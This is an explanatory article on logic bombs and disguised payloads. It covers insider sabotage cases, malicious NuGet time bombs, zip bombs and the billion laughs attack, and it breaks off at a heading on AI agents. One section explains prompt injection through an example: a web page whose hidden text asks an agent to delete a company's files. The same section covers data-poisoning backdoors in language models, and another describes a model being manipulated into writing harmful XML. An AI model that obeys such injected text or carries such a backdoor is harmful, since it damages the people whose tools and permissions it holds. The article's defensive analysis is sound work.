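# Logic bombs and harmful payloads disguised as harmless content, and how they disable automated systems

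## What logic bombs and disguised payloads are

A logic bomb is code hidden in a computer system that does harm once a set condition is met. Many people convicted of planting one were employees or contractors with legitimate access to the system. Related attacks work without a planted program. They disguise a harmful payload as content that a machine routinely handles, such as a compressed archive, a web page or a line of program output, and the harm begins when the machine reads it.

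The name comes from the idea that the code "explodes", as TechTarget's *logic bomb* explains. NIST's *logic bomb*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term as intentionally inserted code that performs a malicious function when specified conditions are met. The entry doesn't mention concealment, but ordinary usage assumes it, since an owner who knows about the code can remove it. A logic bomb therefore has a disguise, a trigger (the condition or input that sets it off) and a payload (the part that does the harm).

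In an invented example, a programmer maintains the script that calculates a company's wages every night. The programmer adds a few lines to the several hundred already there, to check for the programmer's own name in the staff list. While the name is there, the script pays everybody correctly. On the first night after the personnel department deletes the name, the added lines erase the salary records. The script is the disguise, because it has good reason to read the staff list and permission to change salary records. The missing name is the trigger, and the erasure is the payload. Testing the script would probably show nothing wrong, since the name is present in every test. Cancelling the programmer's passwords on the day of dismissal wouldn't help either, because the code runs without any further action by the programmer. A logic bomb triggered by a date or time is called a time bomb. One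 example is Tim Lloyd's program, which wiped a manufacturer's server in 1996.

### Viruses, Trojan horses, backdoors and expiring trials

NIST groups viruses, worms and Trojan horses together as malicious code, and in practice the categories overlap. A virus copies itself into other programs or files. A logic bomb doesn't have to spread, but a virus may carry one. Some viruses were set to release their payload on a Friday the 13th, which gave them time to spread before anyone noticed. A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but has a hidden function, which may run as soon as the user opens the program, without waiting for any other condition. A backdoor is a hidden way into ordinary software, such as an undocumented password, and does nothing until someone uses it.

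Like a logic bomb, trial software that stops working after thirty days is triggered by a date, but it isn't a logic bomb because the user knew about the expiry and accepted it. David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens, pleaded guilty in 2019 to secretly building a technically similar mechanism, which Siemens was not in a position to know about. Tinley's software malfunctioned after a certain time, and Siemens then paid Tinley to fix it.

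### The Newag trains

Disclosure is also central to a dispute over Polish trains, which makes a good test of the definition. In spring 2022 an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), finished overhauling the first of eleven Impuls trains for the Lower Silesian Railways. The manufacturer, Newag, had lost the contract after bidding about $750,000 more than SPS's roughly $5.5 million, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023). The reassembled train would not move. Its computer reported that everything was ready, but the inverters sent no voltage to the motors. A second train had the same problem after its overhaul. Newag attributed the problem to a "safety system" that the roughly 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions did not mention. SPS then hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, who copied the memory of the on-board computers and worked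 out what the software did.

The researchers reported several triggers, which differed from train to train. One disabled the train after it had spent at least ten days inside a GPS-defined area around any of several repair workshops, most of them owned by other companies. Another activated when the software detected from a serial number that a component had been replaced. In one train, the researchers also found code that would make it break down after a million kilometres.

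Another train had a date as its trigger, but the code that checked the date contained a mistake. It reported a failed compressor if the day was 21 or later, the month was 11 or later and the year was 2021 or later. To report a failure on every day from 21 November 2021 onwards, the code would have had to compare whole dates. Because it tested day, month and year separately, the condition held only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, 21 days in each year. The train had a service booked for November 2021, but it went in early and returned to traffic in January 2022, when the month was 1 and the condition was not met. The false compressor fault appeared on 21 November 2022. Woźniak's *Newag admits*, an article on the court case that followed, describes a train that still locks on 21 November and 21 December and recovers on the first of the next month, as expected from the condition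 in the code. A programming error also stopped an administrator's logic bomb at the US company Medco Health Solutions from going off on the administrator's birthday in 2004, and a colleague found it before the next birthday.

On the researchers' account, the case fits most of the definition. The triggers are explicit, and the payload is a denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to the people who rely on it. The disguise was a false fault message and the omission of the payload from the manuals. BadCyber reports that the team analysed the software of 29 trains and found undocumented functions in all but five. Woźniak writes that Poland's national computer emergency response team considered the conclusions trustworthy.

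Newag contests who put the code there and why. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), the company states that it never introduced anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It adds that maintenance is only about 5% of its business, that faults damage the reliability figures it uses to sell new trains, and that SPS took on the job without the necessary software licence. Newag's spokesperson told Woźniak in April 2024 that the source code contains no locking function, and passed on a theory that the hackers' changes had made the trains malfunction.

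Trains had stopped before SPS hired the team, which counts against that theory. So does Newag's own copyright suit, which states that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software. Woźniak sees a legal reason for the concession. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, and if the team corrected none, Newag can argue that the ruling does not protect them. The team changed a set of stored values, which was enough to free most of the trains. None of this proves who wrote the locks, but it leaves Newag's denial without a convincing account of how they got onto the trains.

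In March 2024, Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains, looking for technical measures that limited competition in servicing, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. In *We've not been trained for this*, a talk by members of the Dragon Sector team, q3k counted six official investigations by the end of that year, two of them criminal. Newag has maintained its denial and continued to sue. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) puts the company's claims at more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, with both cases still open in March 2026. The suits concern copyright, competition and reputation, so even a verdict may not settle where the code came from.

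### The Siberian pipeline story

The code in the Polish case can be read, but the evidence for perhaps the most famous logic bomb is largely a memoir. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in 2004 that Soviet agents had stolen control software for a gas pipeline from a Canadian company. The CIA, forewarned by leaked documents (the Farewell Dossier), had supposedly arranged for the company to hide a logic bomb in the software, and the pipeline blew up in Siberia in 1982. The Vindicator's *REAGAN ERA Book reveals sabotage by CIA* relays Reed's claim that American satellites detected the blast and that it killed nobody.

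Reed put the explosion in the summer, while the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) places it around Halloween and treats it as fact. SOFREP's *The Myth of the CIA and the Trans-Siberian Pipeline Explosion* calls the CIA's role an oft-repeated rumour, and a KGB veteran denied it soon after the book came out. The story is best treated as unproven. Reed also observed that once the Soviets knew some of their stolen technology was bogus, they could not tell which equipment was sound. That is plausible whether or not anything exploded, and anyone who finds one logic bomb has the same problem with the rest of the system.

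### Inputs that do harm

To plant a logic bomb, an attacker needs access to the system or to software being delivered to it. An attacker without that access can often still disrupt the system by sending it input, because every input affects what the program reading it does. The part of a program that reads an input and works out its structure is called the parser. Suppose a file begins with the number of records it contains. If the number is 40, the program runs its reading loop 40 times. If the number is 40 billion, a carelessly written program will try to run the loop 40 billion times, so the sender controls how long the program runs without having written any code on that machine. Other values in the file determine which branches the program takes.

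These attacks still have a disguise, a trigger and a payload. The disguise is a familiar format. The trigger is usually the act of reading the input, so the attacker doesn't need to hide a condition in it or wait for one to be met. The payload can do harm in three ways.

A disguised payload can exhaust the resources of the program that reads it. For example, a compression bomb is a small archive that unpacks into more data than the machine's memory or disk can hold. The program that opens it may fail because it follows the rules of the format correctly.

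A disguised payload can run as code. Some file formats can hold commands as well as data. Office documents, for instance, can contain macros, which are small programs that the office software runs. In other cases, a flaw in the parser can cause the computer to run plain data as instructions. Either way, the attacker's code typically gets the same permissions as the program reading the file, so the damage can extend far beyond the file.

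A payload can also work as a message that the reader obeys or reacts to. A forged email in which the managing director tells an accountant to pay an invoice contains no code and is no larger than any other email. It works because the accountant understands and acts on it. Conventional software does not understand prose, so for a long time this kind of attack worked mainly on people. Machines did react to fixed strings, however. If a filter blocks every message containing a certain phrase, anyone who can slip that phrase into a legitimate message can get that message blocked. Machines became vulnerable to requests in plain language when language models arrived.

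### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Providers bill by the token, so a very long answer costs more money. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model's context is all the text available to it at that moment. In a typical product, the context holds the company's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any documents the software has fetched.

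All of this reaches the model as one sequence. Developers mark the source of each passage and train models to prioritize the company's and the user's words over the text of a fetched document. This learned priority can fail. A parser for wage data can reject a letter where a digit belongs, but no comparable rule of grammar makes a sentence in a document count as information and never as a command, because the same sentence can be either.

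An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or browse the web. The surrounding software checks the model's output for tool requests, carries them out, and adds the results, including any text the agent reads, to the model's context before the model continues.

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement with text that an outsider places in a model's context and that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an agent with access to a company's files might be asked to summarise a supplier's web page. The page might include a request that AI systems delete the current project's files, in lettering too faint for a human visitor to notice. The page contains no program for a virus scanner to find, but if the model complies, it deletes the files using the agent's own tools and permissions that the company granted.

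An attacker can also add harmful examples to a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. This may create a backdoor, which in a model means a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Such a backdoor is closer to a logic bomb than prompt injection is, although no identifiable line of code produces the behaviour.

Input validation and sandboxing are common defences against nearly all of these attacks. Input validation checks an input against stated rules before the system acts on it, for example by refusing any file above a certain size. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what a program can read, change, contact or consume, so a harmful input that passes the checks can do less damage.

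## The Omega Engineering time bomb of 1996

Input validation and sandboxing mostly guard against material from outside. They would have done little for Omega Engineering, a maker of measuring instruments that supplied NASA and the US Navy, because its attacker, Tim Lloyd, had built the computer network at the factory he attacked in Bridgeport, New Jersey. Lloyd joined Omega in 1985 as a machinist and became its only network administrator. The company dismissed him on 10 July 1996 after repeated conflicts with colleagues. On the morning of 31 July, the first worker to arrive in the machining department started the file server as usual. The screen showed a message about fixing part of the server, which then crashed.

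The server held the programs that ran the plant's machines. According to trial testimony reported in *Case Study of Insider Sabotage* (Gaudin, 2000), Omega could make 25,000 products and customise them into as many as 500,000 designs. The plant manager, James Ferguson, couldn't find the backup tape or any copies of the programs on the workstations. He had the machines keep running whatever programs workers had loaded the day before. Some ran for weeks, until they had overfilled the stockroom or used up their raw material. Judge Sloviter's appeal opinion, *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (2001), put the loss at about 1,200 programs.

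Lloyd had been in charge of the backups and had taken the tape on 1 July. When asked for it after the crash, he claimed to have left it in a desk drawer at work, but Ferguson had helped clear out that desk. In August, Secret Service agents searched Lloyd's home and found two backup tapes, one labelled with his name and the date 1 July 1996. Someone had erased both by reformatting them the day before Ferguson came to the house to plead for the tape. Government witnesses said that in late June Lloyd had ordered staff to save their files only on the server. The defence disputed this, and two former employees testified that they had kept their own copies on floppy disks and could go on working.

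### The six lines

Omega called in Ontrack, a data recovery firm in Minnesota, which copied the server's disk and worked on the copy. After months of work Ontrack gave up on the programs, and one of its directors, Greg Olson, began looking for the cause. Olson searched the raw contents of the disk for commands that people use to delete files in bulk. The search led to six lines, which did the following in order:

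1. Compare the date with 30 July 1996, and continue only if that day had passed.
2. Select the server's storage volume.
3. Log in an account named 12345 alongside whichever employee had just logged in. The account had full supervisory rights and no password.
4. Move to a public directory that all users shared.
5. Run a deletion tool on every file and folder on the server, answering "yes" in advance to the question of whether to delete them.
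6. Purge everything deleted, so that nobody could restore it.

The third line gave the code permission to delete everything, regardless of who logged in first. The sixth line purged the deleted files, making the damage permanent. An Ontrack witness compared ordinary deletion to dropping a sheet of paper into a bin, and purging to shredding the bin's contents and throwing the pieces in the air.

The fifth line used a deletion tool disguised under the name FIX.EXE, which was not part of NetWare, the server's operating system. Olson pulled 670 program files off the disk and tested them one at a time. One behaved like DELTREE, a standard Microsoft tool that removes a folder and everything in it, but somebody had changed the message it displayed while working through the files from "deleting" to "fixing".

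An employee who saw "deleting" scroll past might have cut the power and saved part of the disk, but "fixing" gave them a reason to wait. The false message only had to be believable for the few seconds the deletion took. The code had needed much less disguise in the preceding months because only Lloyd looked after the server. Omega didn't hire another administrator after dismissing him, and nobody inspected the machine.

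### The clock test and the date of the crime

To test whether the six lines could have caused the loss, Olson made an exact copy of the server, attached a workstation, and logged in with the clock set to a series of dates. Nothing unusual happened on 1 January 1996, 30 April, 29 July or 30 July. When he logged in with the clock set to 31 July, the screen displayed a message about fixing an area of the system, and every file disappeared.

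The U.S. Department of Justice nevertheless dates the act to 30 July, both in its account of the indictment and in its own description of events, probably because that date was written in the code and Olson called it the trigger date in court. But the code required that 30 July had passed and that somebody logged in. Both conditions were first met on the morning of 31 July. Lloyd didn't have to do anything on either day. The prosecution argued throughout that Lloyd had planted the code before the dismissal, while still able to reach the server directly.

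Olson also found three earlier versions, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May 1996. The first two differed from the final code in a single line, which directed the deletion at a small test folder. The third matched the final code exactly. According to the justice department, Lloyd stayed late on those three evenings, ran the tests successfully and restored the data without the company noticing, but according to Sloviter's summary of the time cards, he stayed late on those days or just days earlier. If the May version ran in full, including the purge, only a backup could have restored the files, and Lloyd controlled the backups.

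### Conviction, reversal and sentence

A jury in Newark convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage in May 2000 but acquitted him of transporting about $50,000 worth of stolen equipment. The case was the first US federal prosecution for computer sabotage. The defence had argued that the deletion could have been an accident or another employee's work, and Omega's poor security supported that argument. One prosecution witness conceded that at least seven employees had supervisory access. A defence witness who had helped to install the network testified that anyone who logged in had supervisory access.

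That undermines the claim that only Lloyd could have done it, but it doesn't explain the best evidence in the case. Olson found the same six lines on a hard drive from Lloyd's home, which also held Lloyd's chequebook software and personal letters. On the day of the crash, Lloyd told another company's recruiters that "everybody's job at Omega is in jeopardy".

Days after the verdict, a juror told the trial judge that, during deliberations, they had seen a television report on the Love Bug, a virus that had spread around the world by email. The judge thought the report might have led jurors to think Lloyd could have attacked remotely, which the prosecution had never argued, and ordered a new trial. The appeal court reversed that decision in October 2001, holding that the virus was unrelated to the facts of the case and would not have swayed an average juror. In 2002 the trial judge sentenced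 Lloyd to 41 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $2 million in restitution, as Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* reported. Lloyd had denied the crime in an interview after the verdict.

The justice department estimates Omega's losses at more than $10 million, counting damage, lost contracts and lost productivity. Much of this estimate rests on the testimony of Omega's chief financial officer, who blamed the crash for a 9% fall in sales over two years, worth about $10 million. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, though sales had risen every year since 1962. Computerworld also reports 80 layoffs and a $2 million cost for rewriting the programs.

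### A trigger tied to the dismissal itself

Lloyd's code was triggered by a date, which would have arrived even if Omega had kept Lloyd on. Davis Lu, a software developer in Ohio, chose a condition that only the employer could meet. The justice department does not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites a local report that it was Eaton, a power management business. A reorganisation in 2018 had reduced Lu's responsibilities and access. By August 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu had planted several pieces of malicious code. One kept starting new threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) without ending old ones, until the servers crashed or hung. Another checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company's central directory of users and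 locked everybody out if it wasn't.

The company disabled Lu's account on 9 September 2019, and the lockout affected thousands of users around the world and caused hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses. The U.S. Department of Justice gave two slightly different descriptions of what happened that day. *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code* describes a termination, while the department's later sentencing release states that the company placed Lu on leave and asked for the laptop back. Both give October 2019 as the end of Lu's employment, which is more consistent with leave. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison that August.

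Lu disguised his code less carefully than Lloyd did. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", so almost anyone who read it could have guessed its purpose and author. But it ran on a server that only Lu could use. Lu's other sabotage had caused crashes, and engineers traced the code to that server while trying to explain them, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*.

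### Two bombs that colleagues found first

An unrelated fault also led to the discovery of the Medco bomb. Yung-Hsun Lin, an administrator at the prescription management company, wrote it in October 2003, fearing layoffs. It would have wiped more than 70 servers, including a database that pharmacists used to check whether a patient's drugs conflicted. Lin was not laid off but left the code in place. After the bomb failed on Lin's birthday, 23 April 2004, Lin corrected the error that September and reset the code for the same day in 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer "Logic Bomb"* (2006). On 1 January 2005, another administrator investigating a system error found the code inside other scripts, where it had been for about fifteen months. Lin pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

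The mortgage company Fannie Mae took five days to discover malicious code planted by Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer. The company dismissed Makwana on 24 October 2008, two weeks after Makwana had changed server settings without permission. According to *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* (Prince, 2009), which draws on an FBI affidavit, the procurement department controlled contractors' access and did not end Makwana's until late that evening. In the meantime, Makwana added the code to a legitimate script that ran at nine every morning to check the servers' connections to storage. About a page of blank lines separated the malicious code from the real script, so a reader who stopped at the apparent end would have missed it.

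On 29 October a senior engineer found the code, which was due to run on 31 January 2009. It would have spread to every server on the network, about 4,000 according to the affidavit, and destroyed their data. The bomb never went off, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) records a sentence of 41 months, the same as Lloyd's.

### Time bombs in borrowed code

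Lloyd, Lu, Lin and Makwana all had accounts on the systems they attacked. A stranger can get malicious code onto such systems by publishing useful software and waiting for programmers to install it. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes a case that the security company Socket reported in November 2025. NuGet is a public registry of ready-made components for Microsoft's .NET programming platform. Someone using the name shanhai666 had published twelve packages there in 2023 and 2024. Three were clean, while the other nine worked as advertised but also carried about 20 malicious lines among thousands of legitimate ones. Programmers had downloaded the malicious packages 9,488 times.

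Most of the malicious packages help programs use databases. Their hidden code checks the date on each query and, from a set date onward, shuts down the whole program at random, about one time in five. The published code confirms that one package for Microsoft's SQL Server becomes active on 8 August 2027, and that the packages for PostgreSQL and SQLite, along with another for SQL Server, contain a timestamp for 29 November 2028.

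The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, imitates a respected library for communicating with Siemens S7 controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Its random shutdowns begin at once, and its built-in date, 6 June 2028, is when they stop rather than start. Between 30 and 90 minutes after the program starts, about 80% of the commands it sends to the controller also begin to fail without an error message. An operator could change a setting and see no sign of trouble while the machine keeps running on the old value.

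Pandya argues that the random element would make the crashes look like ordinary bugs or failing hardware. That is plausible for a program that seldom uses its database. But Pandya estimates that a program making 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds, and crashes every few seconds from a particular day onwards would soon draw attention. The long delay may protect the attacker better, since whoever installed the package in 2024 could well have changed jobs by 2028. NuGet has since removed the packages, as SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* notes, but this does not remove copies already built into other software.

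### Why testing misses triggers

Olson's clock test worked because Olson had already found the code and read the date in it. A tester who suspects nothing has to guess the date. Moving the clock ten years ahead would have exposed Lloyd's time bomb, because any date after 30 July 1996 would have set it off. The same jump could miss a trigger confined to certain days, such as Lin's birthday or the 21 days a year on which the Newag train reported a false fault. It would mislead a tester of Sharp7Extend, because the random shutdowns stop once the clock passes June 2028. Even on the right date, a tester who ran a single query on one of the database packages would by chance see nothing wrong four times out of five, and ten queries would all pass about one time in nine.

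Moving the clock would never have exposed Lu's code, because its trigger didn't depend on the date. A tester could have found it by disabling Lu's account on a copy of the network, but would have had no reason to pick that account without suspecting Lu. A computer could test each account in a company of 5,000, but if the trigger required two particular accounts to be disabled, it would have to try about 12.5 million pairs. An attacker can also use a file name, a sum of money or a combination of events as the trigger, so no set of tests can cover every possible condition. Testing for triggers that a language model has learned in training raises the same problem, and the model contains no readable statement of the condition.

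It is often easier to look for the payload than for the trigger. Programs compare dates for many innocent reasons, but few need to delete an entire server or shut themselves down in the middle of a query. Olson found the Omega code by searching for deletion commands, and Pandya recommends scanning new packages for shutdown calls and for behaviour that depends on time or chance. This method has limits too. A search for the standard deletion tool by name would have missed the fifth line of the Omega code, which used the false name FIX.EXE. Olson noticed the purge command in the sixth line.

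### Defences against insiders

Gaudin's checklist for employers includes a rule that at least two people should examine code before it goes into use. A second reader would have had a good chance of catching the Omega code, which was six lines long, and Lu's, whose name described the condition that triggered it. A reviewer is less likely to catch 20 lines hidden in a working library of thousands, particularly if they assume that a popular package is sound. Review also fails if the code's author can bypass it. Lloyd, Lin and Makwana could all change live servers directly, so a review rule would have worked only if they chose to follow it.

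Separation of duties is meant to close that gap by dividing a sensitive job so that no one can complete it alone. One employee might write a change and another install it, with neither able to touch the backups. Omega instead let Lloyd hand out passwords, load programs, maintain the server and keep the tapes. Before the dismissal, Ferguson had asked Lloyd to give three other people access to the server. Lloyd never did, and the company went ahead with the dismissal anyway. Tighter limits on what any one account could delete would also have reduced the damage.

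Employers commonly cancel a departing employee's access immediately. This would have prevented the attack at Fannie Mae, because Makwana planted the code in the hours after his dismissal, before his access was cancelled. It made no difference at Omega, where the code was already in place, and it triggered the code at Lu's company. Delaying the cancellation would give an angry employee more time, so a company can instead have a second administrator inspect the scripts and servers under that person's control before the dismissal, and disable the account on a copy of the system first. This takes time and requires a spare administrator, which Omega did not have because Lloyd was its only one.

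Backups help whatever the trigger was, as long as the attacker can't reach them. Gaudin recommends storing a current copy at another site, making people sign tapes in and out, and reassigning backups if the person responsible for them comes under suspicion. At Omega, even an intact full backup from 1 July would probably have contained the time bomb, since Olson testified that it was on the server before 21 February 1996. If Ferguson had restored everything and let an employee log in on 1 August, the date check would have passed and the code would have deleted the files again.

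## Archives that exhaust the programs that open them

A stranger can deliver a compression bomb as an email attachment, an upload or a web page. Unlike the six lines of code at Omega, it doesn't have to be on the server beforehand, and it needs only a program there that will unpack it.

### How a small file becomes a huge one

Compression saves space by describing repetition instead of writing it out. A file of a million zeros can shrink to a short list of instructions to write a zero and keep copying it. The program that unpacks the file still has to produce all million zeros, so the size of the packed file is a poor guide to how much work unpacking it takes.

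One pass of DEFLATE, the usual compression method in zip files, can't expand data by more than 1,032 to 1. Each of its copy instructions contains a length (how many bytes to copy) and a distance (how far back to find them). According to zlib's *Technical Details*, one instruction can produce at most 258 bytes and takes up at least two bits, one for the length and one for the distance. An eight-bit byte can therefore hold at most four instructions, which produce up to 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes. In a test, a 50 MB file of zeros compressed to about 49 kB, a ratio close to the limit. Ordinary files usually compress by between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1.

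Even within the limit, a 10 MB attachment can unpack to about 10 GB, enough to crash a program that tries to hold it all in memory. Filling a large disk array this way would take a far bigger attachment, which a mail server would probably refuse.

### 42.zip and nested archives

The best-known zip bomb, 42.zip, dates from 2000 and gets past the limit by putting zip files inside other zip files. This works because a compressed file of zeros is mostly the same copy instruction repeated, so compressing it again shrinks it further. Each layer can in theory multiply the expansion by another 1,032, so two layers allow about a million to one and three allow about a billion to one.

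*A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) reports that 42.zip takes up 42,374 bytes and that unpacking all six of its layers would produce 4.5 petabytes, or 4.5 million gigabytes. Most unzipping programs unpack only the outer layer, which produces about 0.6 MB of further zip files, so 42.zip does nothing to them.

Antivirus scanners can't easily stop at an archive's outer layer, because a virus may be hidden in another archive inside it. Attackers once used zip bombs to tie up scanners while they got malware past them, according to PortSwigger's *Decompression could give modern web apps a touch of the bends*. Developers responded by having scanners unpack only a few layers. That made nested bombs much less useful, but scanners with this limit also miss any virus hidden below it.

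### Many entries, one block of data

Fifield built a zip bomb that expands fully in a single pass, without nested archives. A zip file ends with a directory that lists the files in the archive and records where each one's compressed data begins. Normally each entry has its own data, but Fifield made many entries share one block of highly compressed data, so the unpacking program writes out the same content once for each entry.

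For example, a block of 1,000 bytes might unpack to 1 MB. In the simplest version of the design, the first file takes up 1,078 bytes: the block plus 78 bytes of bookkeeping. Each further file adds only its 47-byte directory entry. An archive with 100 such files would take up 5,731 bytes and unpack to 100 MB, a ratio of more than 17,000 to 1. Each unpacking of the block stays within the DEFLATE limit, but the program unpacks it 100 times.

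The format stores each file's name twice, in the directory and beside the data. In this version, many entries share the same data and the name beside it, so the names can't all match. As a result, the standard Unix unzip program unpacked the archive with warnings, and Python's zip module rejected it. Fifield then found a way to give every entry its own matching record while still sharing the block. In Fifield's simplified model, which ignores the length of the file names, this increases the space each entry takes to about 81 bytes.

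The growth follows from two sums. Suppose that the shared block takes up K bytes and the archive has N entries:

- The packed size is about K + 81N.
- The unpacked size is about 1,032 × N × K.

An archive with N entries and a compressed block of K bytes has a packed size of 81N + K bytes and an unpacked size of 1,032 × N × K bytes. If the whole archive may take up X bytes, then K = X − 81N and the output is 1,032 × N × (X − 81N). The output is largest when the block and the entries each take up half the archive, which makes K = X/2 and N = X/162. The output is then about 1,032 × X² / 324, or 3.2 times the square of the packed size in bytes, so doubling the size of the archive quadruples its output.

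For an archive the size of 42.zip, the formula predicts about 5.7 GB. The real archive has 250 entries and unpacks to 5.5 GB, slightly less because the file names take up space. Fifield published three examples:

| Archive | Packed size | After one pass | After unpacking every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 kB | 0.6 MB | 4.5 PB |
| Fifield's small bomb | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Fifield's medium bomb | 10 MB | 281 TB | 281 TB |
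| Fifield's large bomb | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 4.5 PB |

The medium bomb expands to 281 TB, the most the ordinary zip format allows, because an archive can list about 65,500 files of at most 4.3 GB each. The large bomb uses an extension of the format that removes those limits, but fewer programs support it.

Six of the seven zip parsers that Fifield examined unpacked the small and medium bombs. The seventh reads an archive from beginning to end without reading the directory first, so entries can't make it return to the same data. One of the six was generated automatically from a formal grammar of the zip format, so following a grammar strictly did not protect it. Fifield disputes that unpacking such a file is a bug, since it does not seem to violate the zip specification.

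### The scanner that stopped working

ClamAV is a free antivirus program that mail servers often use to check incoming messages. In August 2019, Böck reported in *clamav* that Fifield's sample files sharply increased the program's processor use and made scans extremely long. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan did not free the processor, and an administrator could not shut the service down gracefully. An attacker could therefore make a mail server unusable by emailing it such an archive. The recipient did not have to open the attachment, because the scanner opened every attachment to check it.

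Böck's stopgap was to turn off scanning of compressed archives. Mail would still be delivered, but any malware in a zip file would arrive unscanned, which is what earlier attackers had wanted their bombs to achieve.

ClamAV's developers had released a first fix the day before Böck's message. According to ClamAV (2019), it detected the overlapping entries that characterise Fifield's design. Fifield soon found that slight variations got past the check and posted the details on the public bug tracker, a step Fifield later called a mishandling of the issue. A second release that month limited scanning time to two minutes by default, and the ClamAV developers considered the flaw resolved.

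The time limit works no matter what makes the scan slow, so an attacker gains little by rearranging the archive. But if each bomb used its full two minutes, 30 emails an hour would still keep one processor core busy, and at 42 kB each they would total less than 1.3 MB. The administrator also has to decide whether to deliver a message when its scan times out. Delivering it lets attackers use a slow archive to get malware through, while blocking it will sometimes hold up a large but legitimate file.

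Fifield notes that 15 antivirus engines timed out on the medium bomb on VirusTotal, a website that runs a submitted file through dozens of such engines. This is weaker evidence than Böck's report, because a timeout on VirusTotal may mean only that a limit worked as intended. No engine timed out on the large bomb, possibly because some could not read the extended format.

### A billion laughs

Growth by reference also occurs outside compressed files. XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document's writer define an abbreviation once and use it repeatedly. The parser replaces each abbreviation with its full text, which may contain other abbreviations.

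The "billion laughs" document exploits this rule. It starts with a short piece of text, traditionally "lol". The first abbreviation stands for ten copies of that text, the second for ten copies of the first, and so on up to the ninth. When the document uses the ninth abbreviation, the parser has to produce 10⁹, or a billion, copies of the text. At three characters each, they take up about 3 GB, although the document is smaller than a kilobyte.

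Each extra level of abbreviations adds one short line and multiplies the output by ten. This exponential growth soon overtakes the quadratic growth of Fifield's archive. The structure resembles the nesting in 42.zip, but an unzipping program can leave inner archives packed, while a parser that expands abbreviations normally expands every level to recover the document's text.

The attack has also affected software built around language models. LangChain, a library for building such software, included a component that parsed XML written by a model. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-1455* (2024), the component relied on a standard Python module with known weaknesses. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) NVD's *CVE-2024-1455* (2024) describes how an attacker could submit the harmful XML directly or try to manipulate the model into writing it. If the model wrote it, a check on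 the user's message might find nothing wrong, because the message would be an ordinary request and the company's own model would produce the dangerous document. The attack was possible only if the company used this component in a service that outsiders could reach.

### Rejecting odd structure or capping the output

A program can block some attacks by rejecting files built in a suspicious way, which takes little computation and is sometimes very effective. For example, a program that never needs XML abbreviations can reject any document that defines one, which stops the billion laughs attack at the first definition.

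A rule for rejecting harmful zip files is harder to write. Mark Adler, a co-author of zlib, wrote a patch for the Unix unzip program that rejects overlapping entries. After the Linux distribution Debian adopted it, the patch caused problems with certain Java packages and a file that Firefox uses, which were legitimate archives with irregular layouts. SUSE, another distribution, chose not to address the flaw. Fifield considers both choices defensible.

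A check for overlaps would also fail to stop 42.zip, which doesn't use them. A company can't safely put the check in a separate program in front of the parser, because the zip format has no single agreed method for finding the directory. Two parsers may therefore find different files in the same archive, and the checker may approve files that the next program never reads. Adding up the sizes stated in the archive is unreliable too, because whoever made the archive wrote them and they may be false. Joran Dirk Greef, a programmer, wrote a stricter parser that rejects overlaps, unused gaps and other irregularities. It is meant to pass on only archives that every later program will read in the same way, though it also refuses some valid ones.

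The alternative is to limit the resources a program can use to open a file, regardless of how the file is built. The program counts the bytes as it unpacks them and stops at a maximum, say 500 MB, whatever size is recorded in the archive. A limit on output alone would not have been enough for ClamAV, because the scarce resource was processor time. A time limit also covers inputs that are slow to process but produce little output, such as text that makes a badly written search pattern run for hours. Memory needs a separate limit because a program can run out of it within seconds.

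Fifield tested a bomb on the software behind Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, which already had a time limit. The bomb expanded as fast as the disk could write until the limit expired. The system then killed the process and eventually deleted the files. The software survived, but on a machine with a fast disk and little free space, the disk might fill before the time limit expires.

Size caps also reject legitimate archives that exceed the maximum, but the owner can predict which files will fail and raise the limit for a known sender. A cap on the ratio of unpacked to packed size is harder to set. Most files stay below 5 to 1, but a blank image or a repetitive log can go much higher and still unpack to a tiny file. Fifield recommends using structural checks as a first filter and relying on outside limits for protection. The ClamAV episode supports this advice, since the structural fix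 lasted only about a day.

### Decompression in crawlers and AI agents

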